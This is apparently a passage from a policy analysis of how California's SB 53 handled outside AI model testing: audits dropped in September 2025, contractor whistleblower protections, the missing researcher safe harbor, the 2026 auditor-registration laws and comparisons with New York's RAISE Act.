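- whether it was independent
- what limits the developer had placed on the assessment, or on what the third party could tell the public or government officials.

These are close to the disclosures the working group recommended, but they applied only to third parties with a contract, which the California report would class as second-party evaluators.

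The July text also forbade developers to retaliate against employees who warned the Attorney General or a federal authority. It counted contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on catastrophic risk. Under a separate clause, a developer could not use a contract to stop an organization it hired to assess risk from giving such a warning. That clause did not mention retaliation, so the developer could presumably have declined to hire the organization again.

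### From evaluation to audit

The committee heard the bill on 16 July and sought stronger requirements. The "Auditing" section of its analysis quotes section 3.2 of the California report at length but stops just before the paragraph on protections for researchers. The committee argued against letting developers assess themselves, comparing it to letting students grade their own exams, and Wiener agreed to add a requirement for annual audits starting in 2030.

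The passage is an argument for testers with no commercial tie to the developer, so it is an odd basis for that amendment, under which the developer would have chosen and hired the auditor.

The auditor would have determined whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to tell. The developer would have had to give the auditor access to its records, and the auditor's team would have needed someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in model safety. A short summary would have gone to the Attorney General within 30 days. The committee wrote that it was in the public interest to check whether developers used "appropriate methodologies" against catastrophic risk, but the amendment did not ask auditors to judge that, so a developer could have passed every year by following a weak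 protocol.

The committee acknowledged that few firms could do this work. It set the date at 2030 to give the market four years to grow and argued that a legal requirement would help create that market.

The bill's statement of principles omits third-party evaluation. In AGORA's copy of the enacted text, the finding that corresponds to the California report's Key Principle 6 keeps only the other two instruments: "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing are key instruments to increase transparency." The July text contained the same sentence, so the omission was not a late concession to industry.

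### What the Legislature cut in September

Further amendments followed on 2 and 5 September. By then, the bill no longer required audits or protected contractors. The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million. Instead of detailed disclosures about outside testers, the bill required only a summary of the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

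The only reason the committee's September analysis gives for narrowing the bill is "to address opposition concerns". The analysis does not identify who asked for which cut, but the letters the committee received offer some clues.

In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had objected to counting contractors as employees, saying this could cause confusion over who is legally an employee. They suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both. The Legislature went further and adopted the term "covered employee", which leaves contractors out. The final wording is also very close to another of the groups' proposals, that developers rely on the documents they already publish about their models, with "only a high-level summary of evaluations and the involvement of third-party assessments".

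The letters say less about the audits. The July letters addressed a version of the bill that did not yet require audits, and the September letter was written after the requirement had been removed. The objection on record is that the auditing market was immature, which the committee had already discussed.

Even after the cuts, three trade groups (the Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) still opposed the bill in September unless the Legislature amended it further. They complained that it singled out developers by size and that a paperwork error could cost $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, writing that it put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates". Labor unions, AI safety groups and the University of California also supported it.

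The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis prepared for the Assembly's floor vote, shows that the audits and the contractors' protection had been removed, so members could see this before voting. According to LegiScan, the Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 the next day.

### What remains in the law

Two provisions on outside testing remain in the enacted text, both applying only to developers above the $500 million threshold. These developers must publish a framework describing how they approach "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new model, they must also summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in their risk assessments.

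Neither provision requires a developer to let anyone test its models. The law does not define a third-party evaluator, so a paid contractor seems to count. The developer also does not have to disclose whether the evaluator was independent or was barred from discussing the results.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework, so a developer has to carry out any outside tests it promises there. The penalty also gives cautious developers a reason to promise little.

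SB 53 also requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the use of a new model. An uninvited researcher can therefore find out which rules her tests might break, but the law does not limit what developers can forbid.

The whistleblower chapter protects a developer's employees. Any of them may report a violation of the act, and those responsible for addressing the risk of serious incidents may also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The committee noted that third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors" are not protected. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, reaches the same conclusion about evaluation companies and points out that AI companies often use contractors for evaluations. It adds that a contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade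 a court that she is an employee.

### Two testers and one flaw

Suppose a developer hires a freelance red-teamer to test a new model before release. She finds a series of prompts that gets the model to give expert-level help making a biological weapon. Her contract forbids her to tell anyone outside the company, and the company releases the model without fixing the flaw. A month later, a university researcher with an ordinary subscription finds the same prompts.

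The July text would have let the red-teamer go to the Attorney General despite her contract if she had reasonable cause to believe that the release posed a catastrophic risk, and the company could not have punished her for it. It would not have given her a right to publish, but the transparency report would have had to mention the limits on what she could disclose, so readers would have known not to take her silence as a sign that the release was safe.

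As enacted, SB 53 no longer overrides her contract or protects her from retaliation. Her best option may be to go through a sympathetic employee on the company's safety team, who would be protected in reporting the finding to the Attorney General. A researcher safe harbor would hardly help her either, because she already had permission to test the model and is bound by a confidentiality clause she accepted as part of a paid job.

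The July whistleblower rules would not have helped the university researcher, because she did no work for the company. The audits would not have helped her much either, because an auditor had no power to restore anyone's account. From 2030, an auditor might have noticed that the company had ignored its red-teamer, if the protocol promised to act on such warnings.

SB 53 as enacted requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, and it lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But most events that qualify involve harm that has already happened, and the office may choose not to review reports from the public. A developer can also still close a researcher's account over the prompts she used, which a safe harbor would prevent if she kept to its conditions.

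### Why nobody drafted a safe harbor

The July text had no safe harbor, so the September concessions can't have removed one. The legislative analyses don't record anyone proposing the idea, objecting to it or estimating its cost.

Even the bill's supporters did not ask for a safe harbor. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reprints a letter from the Secure AI Project (one of the bill's three sponsors) and allied groups. They credit SB 53 with carrying out four of the California report's recommendations: publishing how developers manage risk, publishing pre-release test results, reporting incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. The letter does not mention researchers who risk being banned for testing models.

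The report's advice on responsible disclosure reached legislators through the bill's opponents. The trade groups quoted its warning that details of specific vulnerabilities "should be disclosed carefully" to argue that developers should have to publish less. In the report, that advice was meant to go with protection for the people who find the vulnerabilities.

SB 53 may lack a safe harbor for several reasons. The report did not recommend that the Legislature enact one. The bill is about catastrophes, while much of the research that companies' terms forbid concerns smaller harms, such as bad advice to a suicidal teenager. Legislators may also have doubted how much a state could do about claims under federal law. These are guesses, and it is just as possible that nobody with influence over the bill thought of including a safe harbor.

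### The auditor laws of 2026

Audit provisions returned a year later, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, as Xinhua reported in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit".

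As Xinhua describes them, the new laws govern who may do the checking but do not themselves require audits. A covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Another law would have to make that audit compulsory, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement in 2025. Xinhua's account therefore fits Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*, which calls SB 813's scheme voluntary, better than CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, which suggests that companies must now submit to audits.

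SB 813 became less ambitious before it became law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for auditors, one for compliance with California law and one for a higher level of safety. McNerney's original 2025 proposal also included a safe harbor for developers. If an approved body had certified a company's model, the company would have had a defense in some lawsuits over harm the model caused. Xinhua's report on the signed law mentions no such defense, but the report is short and could have left it out.

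The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills, objecting that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

In July 2025 the committee named AB 1018, also by Bauer-Kahan, and SB 420, by Senator Steve Padilla, among proposals that had raised the same worry about a shortage of auditors. Both bills are mainly about automated decision systems, such as software that helps choose whom to hire, so they have little to do with testing chatbots for dangerous answers. In its 2026 analysis of SB 813, the committee wrote that California had not yet enacted any independent audit requirement for AI.

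The new laws probably change little for uninvited researchers. A person who tests a chatbot from her own account is not assessing a company's internal controls, so the ban on unregistered auditors should not apply to her. But registering as an auditor would not protect her account either.

The 2026 session seems to have produced no researcher safe harbor. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September Newsom had signed bills on chatbots and independent audits. The bills still awaiting his signature applied to employers, advertisers, online platforms, healthcare providers, AI developers and attorneys, among others. His deadline passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so a new proposal would have to wait for the next session.

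### Compliance, Washington and New York

It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has made developers more open about outside testing. In January 2026, LawAI identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue thresholds. If that was right, the two provisions on third parties applied only to OpenAI at the time. Anthropic had told legislators that the bill would formalize practices it and many competitors already followed, so companies that describe outside testing in their published documents might have done so without the law.

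From January 2027, SB 53 requires state agencies to produce annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports, and to advise on whether the act's definitions should be updated. It does not require any agency to track how developers use outside evaluators.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not suspend SB 53, which stops applying only where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard only for incident reporting, so the duties concerning third-party evaluators would remain.

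In July 2025 the California committee pointed to the independent audits in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to support adding audits to SB 53. It called them "arguably the most significant difference" between the two bills, but it was citing an earlier version of the New York bill. When it compared the bills again in September, it no longer listed audits as a difference, even though SB 53 had just lost its audit requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The final law does not appear to require audits.
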